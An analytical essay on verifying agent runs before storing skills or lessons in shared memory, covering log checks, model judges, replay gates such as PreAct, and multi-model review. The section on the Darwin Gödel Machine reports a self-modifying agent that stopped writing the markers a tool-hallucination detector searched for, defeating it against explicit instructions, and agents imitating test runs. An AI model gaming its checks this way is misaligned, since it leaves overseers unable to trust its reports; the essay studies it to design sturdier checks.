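Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, found a case where checking the log would have changed what an agent stored. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns successful runs on websites into small Python functions for later agents to call. Before storing a function, ASI tests it by having an agent redo a task with the function as its first step. If the function fails, the agent can still finish the task by clicking and typing as usual. If it does, the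 run passes and ASI stores the broken function.

On the shopping tasks of WebArena with GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of functions failed at that first step. Over half of those failures still ended in a pass, which comes to about 17 doubtful functions per run. An end-state check would also have passed these functions, because the task really was finished. The error message from the function call showed that the function had failed.

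Recording all four items takes some storage but no further model calls, because the harness already runs the commands. Together, the items can establish that a particular test command ran on a particular version of the code, ended without reporting failure, and used unaltered tests, but they don't establish that the program is correct.

### When the agent can edit the evidence

The imitated test run came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own harness, which makes it harder to say what lies outside the agent's control. The system replaces the original Gödel Machine's proofs with experiments. It starts from one coding agent with two tools, for running commands and for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, then proposes and makes a change to its own code, which produces a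 new agent. The new agent attempts ten tasks from a coding benchmark, fifty more if it can still edit code, and up to 200 in all if it ranks near the top. After 80 rounds, the best score on the SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20% to 50%.

The archive is a shared memory whose records are modified agents. Admission is looser than this testing suggests, because a new agent gets in if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, however poorly it scores. The score matters later, when the system picks parents, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents deliberately, and the line that led to the best agent did include two drops in performance. But a wrongly high score can still do harm, because it makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent, and its descendants inherit whatever produced the score.

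To see whether the system could eliminate the imitated tool calls, the researchers ran it for 150 rounds with a different goal. Each agent attempted three tasks and earned a point on each if its log contained no imitated tool use. An agent that earned this point could earn a second on the same task by using tools in every call to the model.

The detector relied on markers. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code recorded the call with special strings of text. A model that imitated a tool call tended to copy these strings along with everything else, so a marker in the model's plain text gave the imitation away. (An imitation that left out the markers would presumably have escaped.)

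Agent 96, one of two resulting agents that stand out, scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried ways of acting on them. One was to delete an imagined tool call from the output when no real call matched it, which is a partial but honest fix.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer catch it. The code change replaced the markers with a tidier format, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", and a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it.

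The researchers hid the detection functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of cheating, which they call objective hacking, was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no counts. Each parent looks for a change that will raise its score, and if it can read the detector, the easiest way may be to avoid whatever the detector searches for. The search then favours any agent that happens to do this, whether or not the cheating was deliberate.

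The detector was hidden, but its markers came from code that the agent was allowed to edit, so agent 114 could defeat the detector without seeing it. A sturdier design would record tool calls in the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agent runs, and compare every call the agent reports with that outside record. Deleting the agent's own log would then produce a mismatch instead of a perfect score.

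This matters for any self-modifying agent, because a log kept by the harness offers no protection if the agent can rewrite the harness. The successor system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents rewrite even the procedure that generates their improvements, but it keeps the evaluation fixed throughout and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents too. The agent being scored can't edit a fixed evaluation, although that evaluation can still reward the wrong thing.

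### When the agent checks its own work

Most agents don't invent their test runs. They really do run a check, and then trust it too much.

Luo and colleagues measured how far that trust is justified on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Ten models attempted every task three times in the same simple harness, which never told them to check their work. For each attempt, the researchers identified the candidate, meaning the first complete solution the agent could have handed in. They rebuilt it by replaying the recorded commands in a fresh environment, then ran the official test on it. This showed whether the candidate was correct when the agent began checking it, so they could compare the official result with what the agent's own check had shown.

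A check's outcome could be an error, no error, or nothing usable. The measures follow from setting that outcome against the official test.

| Measure | Definition | Average | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of candidates that the agent checked at all | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong candidates whose check showed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
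| Error-signal precision | Share of error signals where the candidate was in fact wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct pass rate | Share of right candidates whose check showed no error | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Verification pass reliability | Share of candidates with no error showing that were in fact right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair success rate | Share of detected errors that the agent went on to fix | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

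The check missed 38.6% of wrong candidates, almost always because it showed no error. Fewer than 1% of all checks produced nothing usable. A memory that admitted every solution whose first check showed no error would therefore hold almost as many wrong solutions as right ones. An error signal is much better evidence, since candidates that triggered one were wrong more than nine times in ten.

The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the study counted any deliberate look at the result as a check, including listing a directory to see whether a file existed. It also counted a successful narrow check as a pass, even if the check covered only one of the task's requirements. So agents reliably check something, but it is often the wrong thing.

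Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong candidates, while the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%. This is probably because a weak model's faulty program often crashes when the model first runs it, while a strong model's runs smoothly but gives a subtly wrong answer. Still, when GPT-5.5's check found no error, the candidate was right 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because far more of GPT-5.5's candidates were right to begin with.

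The measures cover only the first round of checks, so they understate how many errors agents eventually fix. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 49% at the candidate stage to 79% at the end. Repairs of errors found in the first round account for only about 19 of those 30 points, and later checks presumably account for much of the rest. Across all ten models, accuracy rose from 32% to 57%. Self-checking clearly helps an agent do the task, but it is poor at identifying which solutions are right, which a gate must do reliably.

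These numbers warrant some caution. Three language models did the labelling, and on 20 attempts that people had reviewed, each model fully matched the human labels 77% to 87% of the time. All three picked exactly the same candidate point in 74% of cases, and a majority vote settled most of the others. The right-or-wrong verdicts are more reliable because they came from the official tests, and 98% of the replays worked. Another harness might produce different rates.

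Luo and colleagues also show that training can improve checking. They had a stronger model check and repair a smaller model's candidate, then trained the smaller model on those checks and repairs. Its final accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, though part of the gain came from better first attempts rather than better checking. This approach also changes the model's weights.

### A language model as the judge

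Many tasks, such as finding the best-reviewed lamp under a certain price, have no automated test that can confirm the agent's answer. Builders of memory systems usually have a language model judge it instead.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern that many others now follow. After each task, a model receives the request and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure, with no correct answer to compare against. Lessons about what works, drawn from successes, and what to avoid, drawn from failures, then go straight into the memory. Because web pages are long, the trajectory contains the agent's reasoning at each step instead of the pages it saw, so the judge is reading the agent's own account. If the agent wrote "the contact is now saved" when it wasn't, nothing the judge reads would show that the contact is missing. *Routed Continual Learning*,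 by another team, uses a version of the labelling prompt that also restricts the judge to the request and the trajectory, and the judge is the same model that did the task.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on the WebArena shopping tasks. To test whether its errors mattered, they flipped a set share of the true labels at random, from none to half. The agent's success rate barely changed between 70% and 90% accuracy, though perfect labels gave the best result. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to a noisy judge.

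There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Random flips spread errors evenly over all tasks, but a real judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of task. This can fill one topic in the memory with false records while the judge's overall accuracy still looks good. Zhao and colleagues also found that ReasoningBank worked nearly as well with garbled lessons as with real ones. If the content of a lesson hardly matters, its label will hardly matter either, which could explain the robustness.

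Hajimiri and colleagues later found the labels to be much worse. They re-ran ReasoningBank with newer models and compared its labels with WebArena's own scoring.

| Tasks | Attempts labelled successful that had failed, Gemini 3 Flash | The same, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Reddit-style forum | 30.2% | 60.0% |
| Shop administration | 42.6% | 48.1% |

The shopping figures for Gemini 3 Flash imply that about 82 of 187 attempts actually succeeded. The judge passed 96 attempts, of which 45 were real successes, so its precision as an admission gate was 47% and its recall was 55%. Passing attempts at random would have given a precision of about 44%.

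Some of the gap from the original 72.7% may come from the scoring, because Hajimiri and colleagues replaced the scoring procedure in ReasoningBank's published code with the standard one. The models also differ. Still, a system has a serious problem when most of the attempts it labels as "successes" failed. Its later agents do notice the lessons, referring to at least one in more than 95% of the Gemini runs.

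Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the judge's errors more to limited evidence than to limited ability. The judge sees the agent's text and sometimes a view of the last page, but not the earlier pages, so it can't tell whether the agent found a price on a page or made it up. A more capable model would be missing the same evidence. Showing the judge every page would fix that, but they estimate that this would take hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which model use is measured and billed) for a ten-step task on long pages, more than the task itself used.

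### How accurate model judges are

The best way to measure a judge is to compare its judgments with those of people who have watched the same attempts. AgentRewardBench established this approach in 2025 with 1,302 attempts by web agents and expert labels for success, side effects and needless repetition. Its judges are now dated, but its labels are still useful. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of those attempts, giving them the address, action and abbreviated reasoning for each step, plus the text of the final page.

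For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of attempts, all on phones. They gathered 931 attempts across 68 apps, had two to four people label each one, and tested six judging methods with five models. Two studies on other topics include smaller comparisons. *EVIDENT* (2026) checked three judges on 126 attempts by agents that work through a screen, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) checked one judge on 80 office-style tasks spanning several applications.

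| Source | Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Models that write out a verdict | not given | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions | not given | 65% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six methods, five models | 76–91% | varies | varies |
| *EVIDENT* | Three models, choosing among four labels | 88–92% | not given | not given |
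| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 100% | 75% |

A gate's precision depends on how many attempts succeeded, so figures from different collections aren't directly comparable. In these collections, 32% of the web attempts succeeded, compared with 53% of the phone attempts. If Kev-4B's true and false positive rates stayed the same on a set with 53% successes, its precision would rise from 65% to about 82%.

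The perfect precision in the last row should also be read with caution, because the judge passed only 15 tasks, all of which people passed too. A judge whose passes were wrong 18% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 15 passes. The judge also failed 5 of the 20 tasks that people passed. And it was judging whether any of three attempts had met every requirement, not whether one particular attempt should be stored in memory.

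The phone study offers some evidence on what a judge should see. The only method that judged from the last screen alone was among the weakest, with 76% to 84% accuracy depending on the model. A simple method that showed the judge screenshots sampled from the whole attempt matched or beat most of the elaborate ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 16 medium-quality screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy, while 192 tiny ones gave 86.6% at about the same cost. Adding the agent's own reasoning to three screenshots raised accuracy by less than two points, so the agent's account helps a little when the judge can also check it against screenshots.

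These results are more encouraging than the argument about missing evidence would lead us to expect. A phone task such as setting an alarm usually leaves evidence on a screen, so a sample of screens is likely to include it. Checking that an agent read forty product reviews is harder, and a high score on phone tasks gives little reason to expect a high score there. Similarly, in *EVIDENT*, judges rarely disagreed with people about whether a task had succeeded, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's answer.

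Human annotators also disagree. In the phone study, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of attempts before discussing their differences. A judge that matches the final labels 91% of the time is therefore already close to what one careful person could manage, and a better model could improve only a little on attempts like these.

Asking a judge about anything a log can settle is therefore wasteful. The log shows whether the agent ran the tests, and a model inferring this from the agent's account can only be less accurate. The harness can first check the log and reject any attempt whose reported actions have no matching calls, then give the judge the log and a sample of screens to assess the rest. None of these studies has tested this combination as a way to decide what enters a shared memory, but it would at least have caught the six Django tests that never ran.

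## Re-running the task from a clean start

Log checks and judges evaluate the attempt, but the memory often stores a program that a model wrote from the log afterwards. The model can drop a step or copy one wrongly, so the program may fail even though the attempt succeeded. Finding these failures requires running the program, because studying the attempt more closely won't reveal them.

For a record that can run, the strongest check goes as follows:

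1. Reset the environment to its state before the attempt.
2. Run the candidate there on its own, without the agent helping.
3. Inspect the end state.
4. Store the candidate only if it ran to the end and the end state is right.

The reset matters because an agent changes its environment as it works, and its result may depend on those changes. *HerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that installs whatever a software project needs to run. While experimenting, the agent may set a temporary variable, change directory, or type a command that it never copies into the final script. The script then works only on that machine. HerAgent therefore reruns the finished script in a clean container, a disposable isolated system, and accepts it only if it works there too. A clean start would also expose the false lesson "a name and a phone number are enough", which held only because the browser had kept the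 previous "company" value.

Running the candidate alone prevents the agent from finishing the task by hand after the stored function has failed, which was possible in Agent Skill Induction.

### PreAct's state machines

In *PreAct*, Li (2026) tested this procedure on agents that operate phones, desktops and websites through the screen. One of the tasks was adding a contact. An ordinary agent looks at the screen, works out where to tap, taps, and looks again, which takes about half a dozen rounds of model use. If someone asks it to add another contact the next day, it repeats the whole process.

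PreAct lets the agent do the task once, then has a model compile the log into a state machine. Each state includes a check on what the screen should show, and the transitions between states contain actions such as tapping or typing. During a replay, PreAct confirms that the screen matches the current state, performs the next action, and checks again. A successful replay doesn't call a model at each step, and on WebArena replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task from scratch.

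Li prints one such program in full, compiled while the agent added the contact Emilia Gonzalez. It has seven states, from "contacts app open" to "contact saved". The first name, last name and phone number are parameters, so the same program can add any contact.

The checks in this program are weaker than the names of its states suggest. The check for "first name entered" looks for the Last name box, which is presumably on the screen as soon as the form opens. The final state, "contact saved", has no screen element to look for. A run could therefore pass every check even if the name never reached the form.

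Li observed this failure in a program for the same task. The program filled in the form, pressed Save, completed all of its steps and reported success, but it created no contact. Li attributes this to a stale field that had left the name blank.

### The loop and its gate

PreAct handles each request like this:

1. A selector looks in the store for a program that fits the request.
2. If it finds one, PreAct replays it. If the replay reports success and covered more than half of the program, PreAct treats the task as done and stops here.
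3. If no program fits, or a check fails partway, the full agent takes over from whatever is on the screen.
4. If the agent fails too, PreAct stores nothing.
5. If the agent succeeds, a language model compiles the log of its run into a new program.
6. PreAct resets the environment to the task's starting state and replays the new program there.
7. The benchmark's evaluator, the scoring program that comes with the test, inspects the result. PreAct stores the new program only if the replay reported success and the evaluator gave it full marks. The new program replaces any older one for the same kind of task.

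Step 7 needs both conditions. Without the evaluator, the contact program would be stored, because its replay ran perfectly. The replay's own report is needed because a phone may silently ignore a malformed action. If the right result is still there from earlier, the evaluator could then pass a program that did nothing. A perfect reset would prevent this, so requiring the report is partly a safeguard against imperfect resets.

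Step 2 has no evaluator, so the loop would not notice if a stored program later stopped working without tripping a screen check.

A separate study suggests how many faults a replay would miss without an evaluator. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs for 84 tasks before anything had run. On 32 tasks, a program failed visibly. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer with no error, and nine of those tasks scored zero. Checking only for errors would have missed those 10 tasks, about a quarter of the 42 faulty cases.

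### Switching the gate off

Li ran each set of tasks twice, starting with an empty store and letting the second run reuse whatever the first had stored. The phone agent used Gemini 3 Flash and the others used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average number of tasks solved in the first and second runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repetitions | Gate on | Gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | 5 | 9.8 → 11.0 (+1.2) | 11.0 → 9.6 (−1.4) |
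| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | 5 | 5.0 → 5.2 (+0.2) | 5.2 → 2.8 (−2.4) |
| WebArena (shop administration) | 12 | 4 | 6.0 → 2.0 (−4.0) | 5.75 → 0 (−5.75) |

With the gate off, the agents did worse at tasks they had already attempted. Li logged five programs that completed every step but scored zero. Besides the contact program, one created a folder in the wrong place, one failed to clear a browser's history properly, and two produced a wrong formula and a wrong chart in a spreadsheet.

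Li used a sign test, which counts the pairs of runs that favoured the gate and calculates the probability of doing at least as well by tossing coins. The gate was ahead in all five pairs on AndroidWorld and all five on OSWorld, which gives $1/2^5$, or about 0.031, for each. On WebArena it was ahead in three pairs and tied in one, which gives 0.125. These probabilities are one-sided. A two-sided test, which also allows for the gate doing harm, doubles them, and then none of the three benchmarks alone is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Pooling all 13 untied pairs gives about 0.0001, but Li acknowledges that repeated runs of the same tasks aren't independent.

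The changes also depend on first-run scores, which should have been about equal because the store started empty with or without the gate. On AndroidWorld they differed by 1.2 tasks, most likely by chance, which inflates the gap between +1.2 and −1.4. In the second run alone, the gated agent solved more tasks than the ungated one, by 1.4 on AndroidWorld, 2.4 on OSWorld and 2.0 on WebArena. It is still ahead in all ten phone and desktop pairs. On WebArena, two of the four pairs now tie, and one of those had favoured the gate only because the ungated agent solved eight tasks in its first run and the gated agent solved seven.

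The second-run averages with the gate on, 11.0 and 5.2, equal the first-run averages with the gate off. This is little evidence that a gated store makes the agent more successful than an empty one, but there is much stronger evidence that an ungated store makes it less successful. Keeping the success rate level is still useful because replays are so much faster.

The gate also mattered more than the checks between steps. When Li let the programs run their actions without those checks, the phone agent solved 0.67 fewer tasks on average over three matched runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

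### Why the WebArena store was nearly empty

On WebArena, the gate rejected about 83% of the programs. The tasks are questions, such as which product sold best in a given year, and the programs answer them by reading a value off a page. Li says that these values had often changed by the rerun and that the programs identified pages by brittle layout details. All seven WebArena programs that Li audited read their answer from a screenshot of changeable content.

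The rejections seem to have been correct. With the gate off, PreAct kept programs of this kind, and all 48 replays in the second runs scored zero. The rejection rate rose only slightly, to 89%, when Gemini wrote the programs instead of Claude.

The four-task drop with the gate on had a different cause. When the gate had rejected everything for a task, the test harness returned "no artifact" in the second run, although step 3 of PreAct's algorithm sends such a task to the agent. Li added that fallback and repeated the experiment. The second-run score rose from 2.0 to 6.25 tasks out of 12, and the drop from the first run shrank from 4.0 tasks to 1.0.

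Muscle-Mem, a tool that records an agent's actions, repeats them blindly, and calls the agent when that fails, also averaged 6.25. Neither approach reduced model use on these tasks. With the fallback, PreAct's second runs used about 65,000 tokens, up from about 50,000 on the first runs. For questions about changing pages, PreAct had almost nothing worth storing, so the gate correctly kept the store nearly empty. If a harness has a strict gate but no fallback, the gate will appear to have caused its failures.

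### How many repetitions repay the check

Verification is slow. On AndroidWorld, the median solve took 47 seconds and verification added 76 seconds (162%). On OSWorld, the median solve took 65 seconds and verification added 141 seconds (217%).

To see when this pays off, measure everything in solves. Let $v$ be the cost of verification and $\rho$ the cost of a replay. After the first solve and $n$ repetitions, an agent with a store has spent $1+v+n\rho$, while an agent without one has spent $1+n$. The two are equal when

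$$n=\frac{v}{1-\rho}.$$

If a replay costs a tenth of a solve, the answer is $1.62/0.9=1.8$ on Android and $2.17/0.9=2.4$ on OSWorld. The store therefore saves time from the second repetition on Android and from the third on OSWorld. (The tenth is itself an approximation, because Li measured the 8.5- to 13-fold speedup on WebArena.)

Li claims that one recurrence is enough. That can't be true of wall time at these medians, because verification takes longer than a solve and one recurrence saves at most one solve. The claim may hold for model fees, since a replay needs no model call at each step and verification is mostly machine time. Ni and colleagues counted fees for their system, SkillCache, which also compiles a finished run into programs and replays them before reuse. Compiling 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost \$67, and reusing each result once saved \$64, so compiling paid for itself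 after 1.1 reuses. With Claude Opus 4.8, it took 1.5 reuses. For the median task, it took 1.3 reuses with Sonnet and 2.2 with Opus.

It is also strange that verification takes 76 seconds when a replay should take about five. Most of that time must go to resetting the phone, evaluating the result, or letting the agent recover when a replay breaks. Li gives no breakdown, but a faster reset might shorten verification considerably.

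Because the harness rejects 83% of programs, it runs about six verifications for each one it keeps. If each verification used as many resources as on Android, a stored program would need about eleven reuses to save what those six used. The check suits chores that recur often and compile well, and is poorly suited to one-off questions.

### What one clean run can miss

PreAct verifies a program by repeating the original request, so a program with Emilia's phone number written into it would pass, then give every later contact her number. SkillCache, which also replays programs with the original values, had this problem. When the researchers changed the requests, three of the programs compiled by Sonnet gave wrong answers because they contained values from the original requests. Rerunning with a different name and number would catch this fault if the end-state check uses the new values.

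A single pass can also be luck. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. Its harness ran each program twice from the same reset scene, and the two runs ended differently in 76 of 741 pairs. Few programs worked at all, however. The totals imply that 77 passed the first run and that 41 of those failed the second.

Filling in a form should vary less than robot grasping, which is unusually erratic, but PreAct's faulty browser-history program also reached the right result in three of five repetitions. A program that works 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing one clean run and about a 22% chance of passing three in a row. More reruns are worthwhile wherever the outcome depends on timing or random choices.

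A clean run also doesn't show that the harness will use the program for the right task. When Li applied a store built from six desktop tasks to 30 unfamiliar ones, the selector picked an unsuitable program for about six of the 30 in each run. The agent solved 55.6% of the tasks on average over three runs, compared with about 67% in a single run without the store.

### Without the benchmark's evaluator

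PreAct's gate decides what to store using the same evaluator that later scores the agent, so its decisions are unlikely to conflict with the scores. No deployed agent has this advantage. A company's agent has no scoring program for a task like "add a contact", so somebody would have to write one.

Checks for simple results are reasonably easy to write. A query that looks for a contact with the requested name and number takes minutes, and because the programs take parameters, the same query works for every future contact. Checks are much harder to write for questions with no known answer.

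A model judge could fill the gap, but less accurately. Suppose that 17% of candidates are correct, close to the share that passed on WebArena, and that the judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. By the contamination formula given earlier, about 35% of the programs it admitted would be false, even though it judges 90% of candidates correctly.

Another option is to rerun the program and require only that it finishes properly. SkillCache runs the plan from start to finish in a fresh sandbox, and if a program crashes or fails to return what it should, a model uses the error messages to repair it. Ni and colleagues compared the repaired and unrepaired versions in cases where this changed the final program. The repaired versions used 59% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 36% fewer with Opus. Their average scores were only slightly better, at 0.406 against 0.368 with Sonnet and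 0.625 against 0.597 with Opus, and neither difference was significant.

Replaying a task without checking its end state mostly makes reuse more efficient. SkillCache compiles every finished run without knowing whether it succeeded and, as one would expect, Sonnet's average score barely changed, from 0.538 before compilation to 0.546 after. Weaker models did benefit from sharing. With programs compiled by Opus, their scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25, to about Opus's own level.

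When there are two versions of a program, agreement between them can serve as the test. *MindForge* (2026) rebuilds two executables from a candidate's script in a new sandbox, runs the same checks on both, and keeps the candidate only if their exit codes, output and error messages match. This test is useful when one version is known to be right, because otherwise both could be wrong in the same way.

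### Actions that nobody should repeat

Re-running a task to verify its outcome also repeats its effects. In a benchmark, the reset removes the first Emilia Gonzalez record before the program adds the second, but in a company's live database the check would leave two. Repeating a payment charges the customer twice, and a reset can't recall an email that has already been sent.

Li acknowledges this limit and suggests substitutes without testing any of them. They establish different things.

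Running the program in a sandbox, against a copy of the database or a test version of the payment service, comes closest to the full check. The harness then inspects the copy. A pass is stronger evidence the more closely the copy behaves like the real system. A test payment service may accept a card that the bank would decline, and a copied login may not expire when the real one does.

A dry run performs every step except the one that can't be undone. For the contact program, it would stop before Save and read the form, which would reveal the blank name. It could not reveal whether the server would reject the phone number, because a dry run never sends the number.

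A read-only check is an end-state check on the original attempt, such as looking for the charge in the payment ledger. It is safe, but it doesn't test the program compiled from the attempt, because that program hasn't run.

Rollback runs the program for real inside a database transaction and then cancels the changes. It works only for effects that the database controls, so it can't undo a confirmation email sent along the way.

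If a program takes parameters, a team can also rerun it harmlessly on the real system. It can test "send a message" by sending one to its own test address, or "pay an invoice" by moving a small sum between its own accounts. If even that is unsafe, the team can mark the program as untested in memory until the next genuine request, when a person watches it run. For payments, a dry run followed by one supervised use seems a sensible minimum.

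### Recording progress on a robot

A robot's physical workspace can't be reset with a keystroke, so Liu and colleagues' method of testing each step from a reset scene works only in simulation. The alternative is to check each action once, just after it happens, and record progress based only on that check.

*AGM* (Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Achievement-Grounded Memory, which lasts for a single episode. A fixed model turns camera images and an instruction into the robot's movements. In the task PickXTimes, the robot must place a cube on a target a given number of times and then press a button. The scene looks the same before every repetition, so the current image doesn't show how many the robot has completed. The memory tracks this with a list of steps and a pointer to the current one.

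The pointer moves only after a check. When the gripper closes, a tracking program follows a grid of points in the camera image and accepts the grasp if the points rise together as the arm lifts. When the gripper opens, a small trained network compares images from before and after and estimates whether the cube is where it should be. The pointer stays in place if a grasp fails and goes back to the grasp if a placement on the target fails.

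| What sets the current step | PickXTimes | BinFill |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer that moves on evidence | 100% | 84% |
| Pointer that moves after every attempt | 32% | 82% |
| No pointer, whole instruction throughout | 36% | 40% |

The results come from 50 simulated episodes per task, and the top row averages two runs. On PickXTimes, a single missed grasp that the memory records as done makes the count wrong. Gao and colleagues conclude that recording attempts can be worse than having no memory. This conclusion goes further than the data, since 32% and 36% are two episodes apart and the "no pointer" row used a differently trained model.

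Checking made almost no difference on BinFill, where the robot drops cubes into a bin. A cube that reaches the release point nearly always lands inside, so counting attempts is about as good as counting successes. Checks are more useful on tasks where attempts fail more often.

BinFill also shows why irreversible actions may need a more lenient check. If the network wrongly rejects a cube that landed in the bin, the robot may add another, making the count permanently wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore accept a drop into the bin if the network estimates at least a 5% probability of success, but require at least 50% for a placement on the target. Without this leniency, success on BinFill fell from 84% to 74%.

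If an agent that pays invoices fails to detect that a payment went through, retrying will pay the supplier twice. When the evidence is unclear, the agent should check again or ask a person before retrying, and the attempt should stay out of shared memory until someone has confirmed what happened.

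## Having other models review a lesson before it is stored

Many records have no code to run because they are plain statements, such as "A name and a phone number are enough to add a contact" or "Ana Ruiz moved here from Sweden." The thorough way to test a lesson is to give it to agents on new tasks and see whether they do better. That takes many attempts per lesson, because agents succeed and fail partly by chance. Having other models read the lesson alongside the evidence and vote on whether to keep it takes much less compute.

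### The Self-Confirmation Trap

The agent that did the task is a bad choice of reviewer, even though it already has all the evidence. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can mistake a wrong but self-consistent attempt for a success, store a lesson from it, and repeat the mistake whenever the memory returns that lesson.

One example comes from a simulated airline service desk. An agent had to rebook a customer's flight and tried to pay with the customer's travel certificate. The airline doesn't accept certificates for changes to an existing reservation, but the agent never recognised this rule and could go on trying. Each step looked reasonable given the one before. If the same model then judges the attempt, it has the same misunderstanding and may approve it. If it does, the memory will hold a lesson such as "use the travel certificate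 to pay for flight changes", which can then be used with the next customer.

In symbols, let $c=0$ mean that an attempt was wrong and $v=1$ mean that the judge approved it. The trap is a high value of

$$P(v=1 \mid c=0),$$

which is the $q$ in the contamination formula given earlier. When one model both acts and judges, $q$ rises on exactly the tasks that the model misunderstands, because the misunderstanding that caused the failure also hides it.

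Zhu and colleagues use a narrower definition when they count traps. They count a stored lesson only if the agent made an error during the task and the lesson endorses or justifies that error. "The airline refused the certificate" is an accurate note about a failure, so it doesn't count. A mistake that first appears when a model writes up a sound attempt doesn't count either, although it still puts a false record in the memory.

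### Two models act and a third writes the lesson

Their remedy is Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), which divides the work among three models from different developers: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7-FP8. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Two of the models attempt the whole task twice each, which gives four trajectories.
2. The third model, which made no attempt, compares the four. It picks the best one as a reference, putting compliance with the rules ahead of accuracy and accuracy ahead of speed, and writes one to three candidate lessons.
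3. The two models that did the task review the candidates separately. Each reads the task, the rules, the tool definitions and all four trajectories, then lists the lessons it would keep.
4. EDV stores a lesson only if it appears on both lists.

Comparing attempts gives the third model evidence that a lone agent lacks. If one attempt used the certificate and another used a gift card, which the airline does accept for changes, the difference suggests what the rule is.

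The reviewers reread the evidence from the original four attempts, but nobody runs the task again, so a lesson's claim about what will work next time remains untested. If all four attempts failed, the third model still picks one as the best. If the booking software accepted a payment that the rules forbid, the log would show a successful payment. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that unanimous approval doesn't guarantee a correct lesson.

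Two details weaken the review. The reviewers are the models that did the task, so both may judge the lesson by the same misconception that spoiled their attempts. The only model that did not attempt the task is the one that wrote the lesson. The review prompt also puts the airline's rules and lessons retrieved from memory in the same field. A reviewer could therefore mistake an earlier false lesson about certificates for company policy and approve a second false lesson because of it. The prompt could easily keep rules and retrieved lessons in separate, labelled fields.

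The prompt also instructs reviewers to reject lessons by default and to discard advice that is vague, repetitive or common sense. EDV may therefore reject some correct lessons because they are uninformative, not because reviewers think they are false.

### What the reviewers caught

Zhu and colleagues tested the review on customer-service tasks for a simulated online shop, from the Retail part of the τ²-bench benchmark. People labelled each candidate lesson correct or incorrect. The researchers then applied several admission rules to the same candidates, so the rules differed only in which lessons they admitted.

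| Admission rule | Precision | Recall | False lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60% |
| Reviewer B approves | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68% |
| Both approve (EDV) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88% |
| Keep the same number at random | 80.0% | 68.0% | 32% |

With no review, one stored lesson in five would be false. One reviewer cuts that to about one in 11, and two cut it to about one in 28. Two reviewers also reject 18% of the correct lessons, compared with 10% or 12% for a single reviewer. That loss seems acceptable for a shared memory, where one false lesson can reach many agents. These rates of false lessons assume that four in five candidates are correct before review, and would be higher if fewer were.

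In a separate comparison, three annotators looked for traps among the lessons that different systems had stored, without knowing which system had written each lesson. They used tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, because a lesson can be a trap only if it endorses an error. EDV's trap rate was 5.0%, compared with 11.0% for the best of the other systems. The paper doesn't report how many lessons each system stored, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell how many traps each memory held.

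### If the reviewers make the same mistakes

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Reviewer A passes 40% of false lessons and reviewer B passes 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would pass a false lesson with probability $0.40\times0.32=0.128$, and the pair would reject

$$1-0.40\times0.32=0.872,$$

or about 87%. The measured figure is 88%, so on these lessons the two models erred almost independently.

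This is encouraging but rests on few cases. Zhu and colleagues don't report the number of candidates, but the smallest pool that fits every percentage in the table is 125 lessons, 25 of them false. If that was the pool, both reviewers passed the same three false lessons, close to the 3.2 expected if their errors were independent. With three misses in 25, the pair's true rejection rate for false lessons could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. At the low end of that range, the reviewers would often miss the same false lessons.

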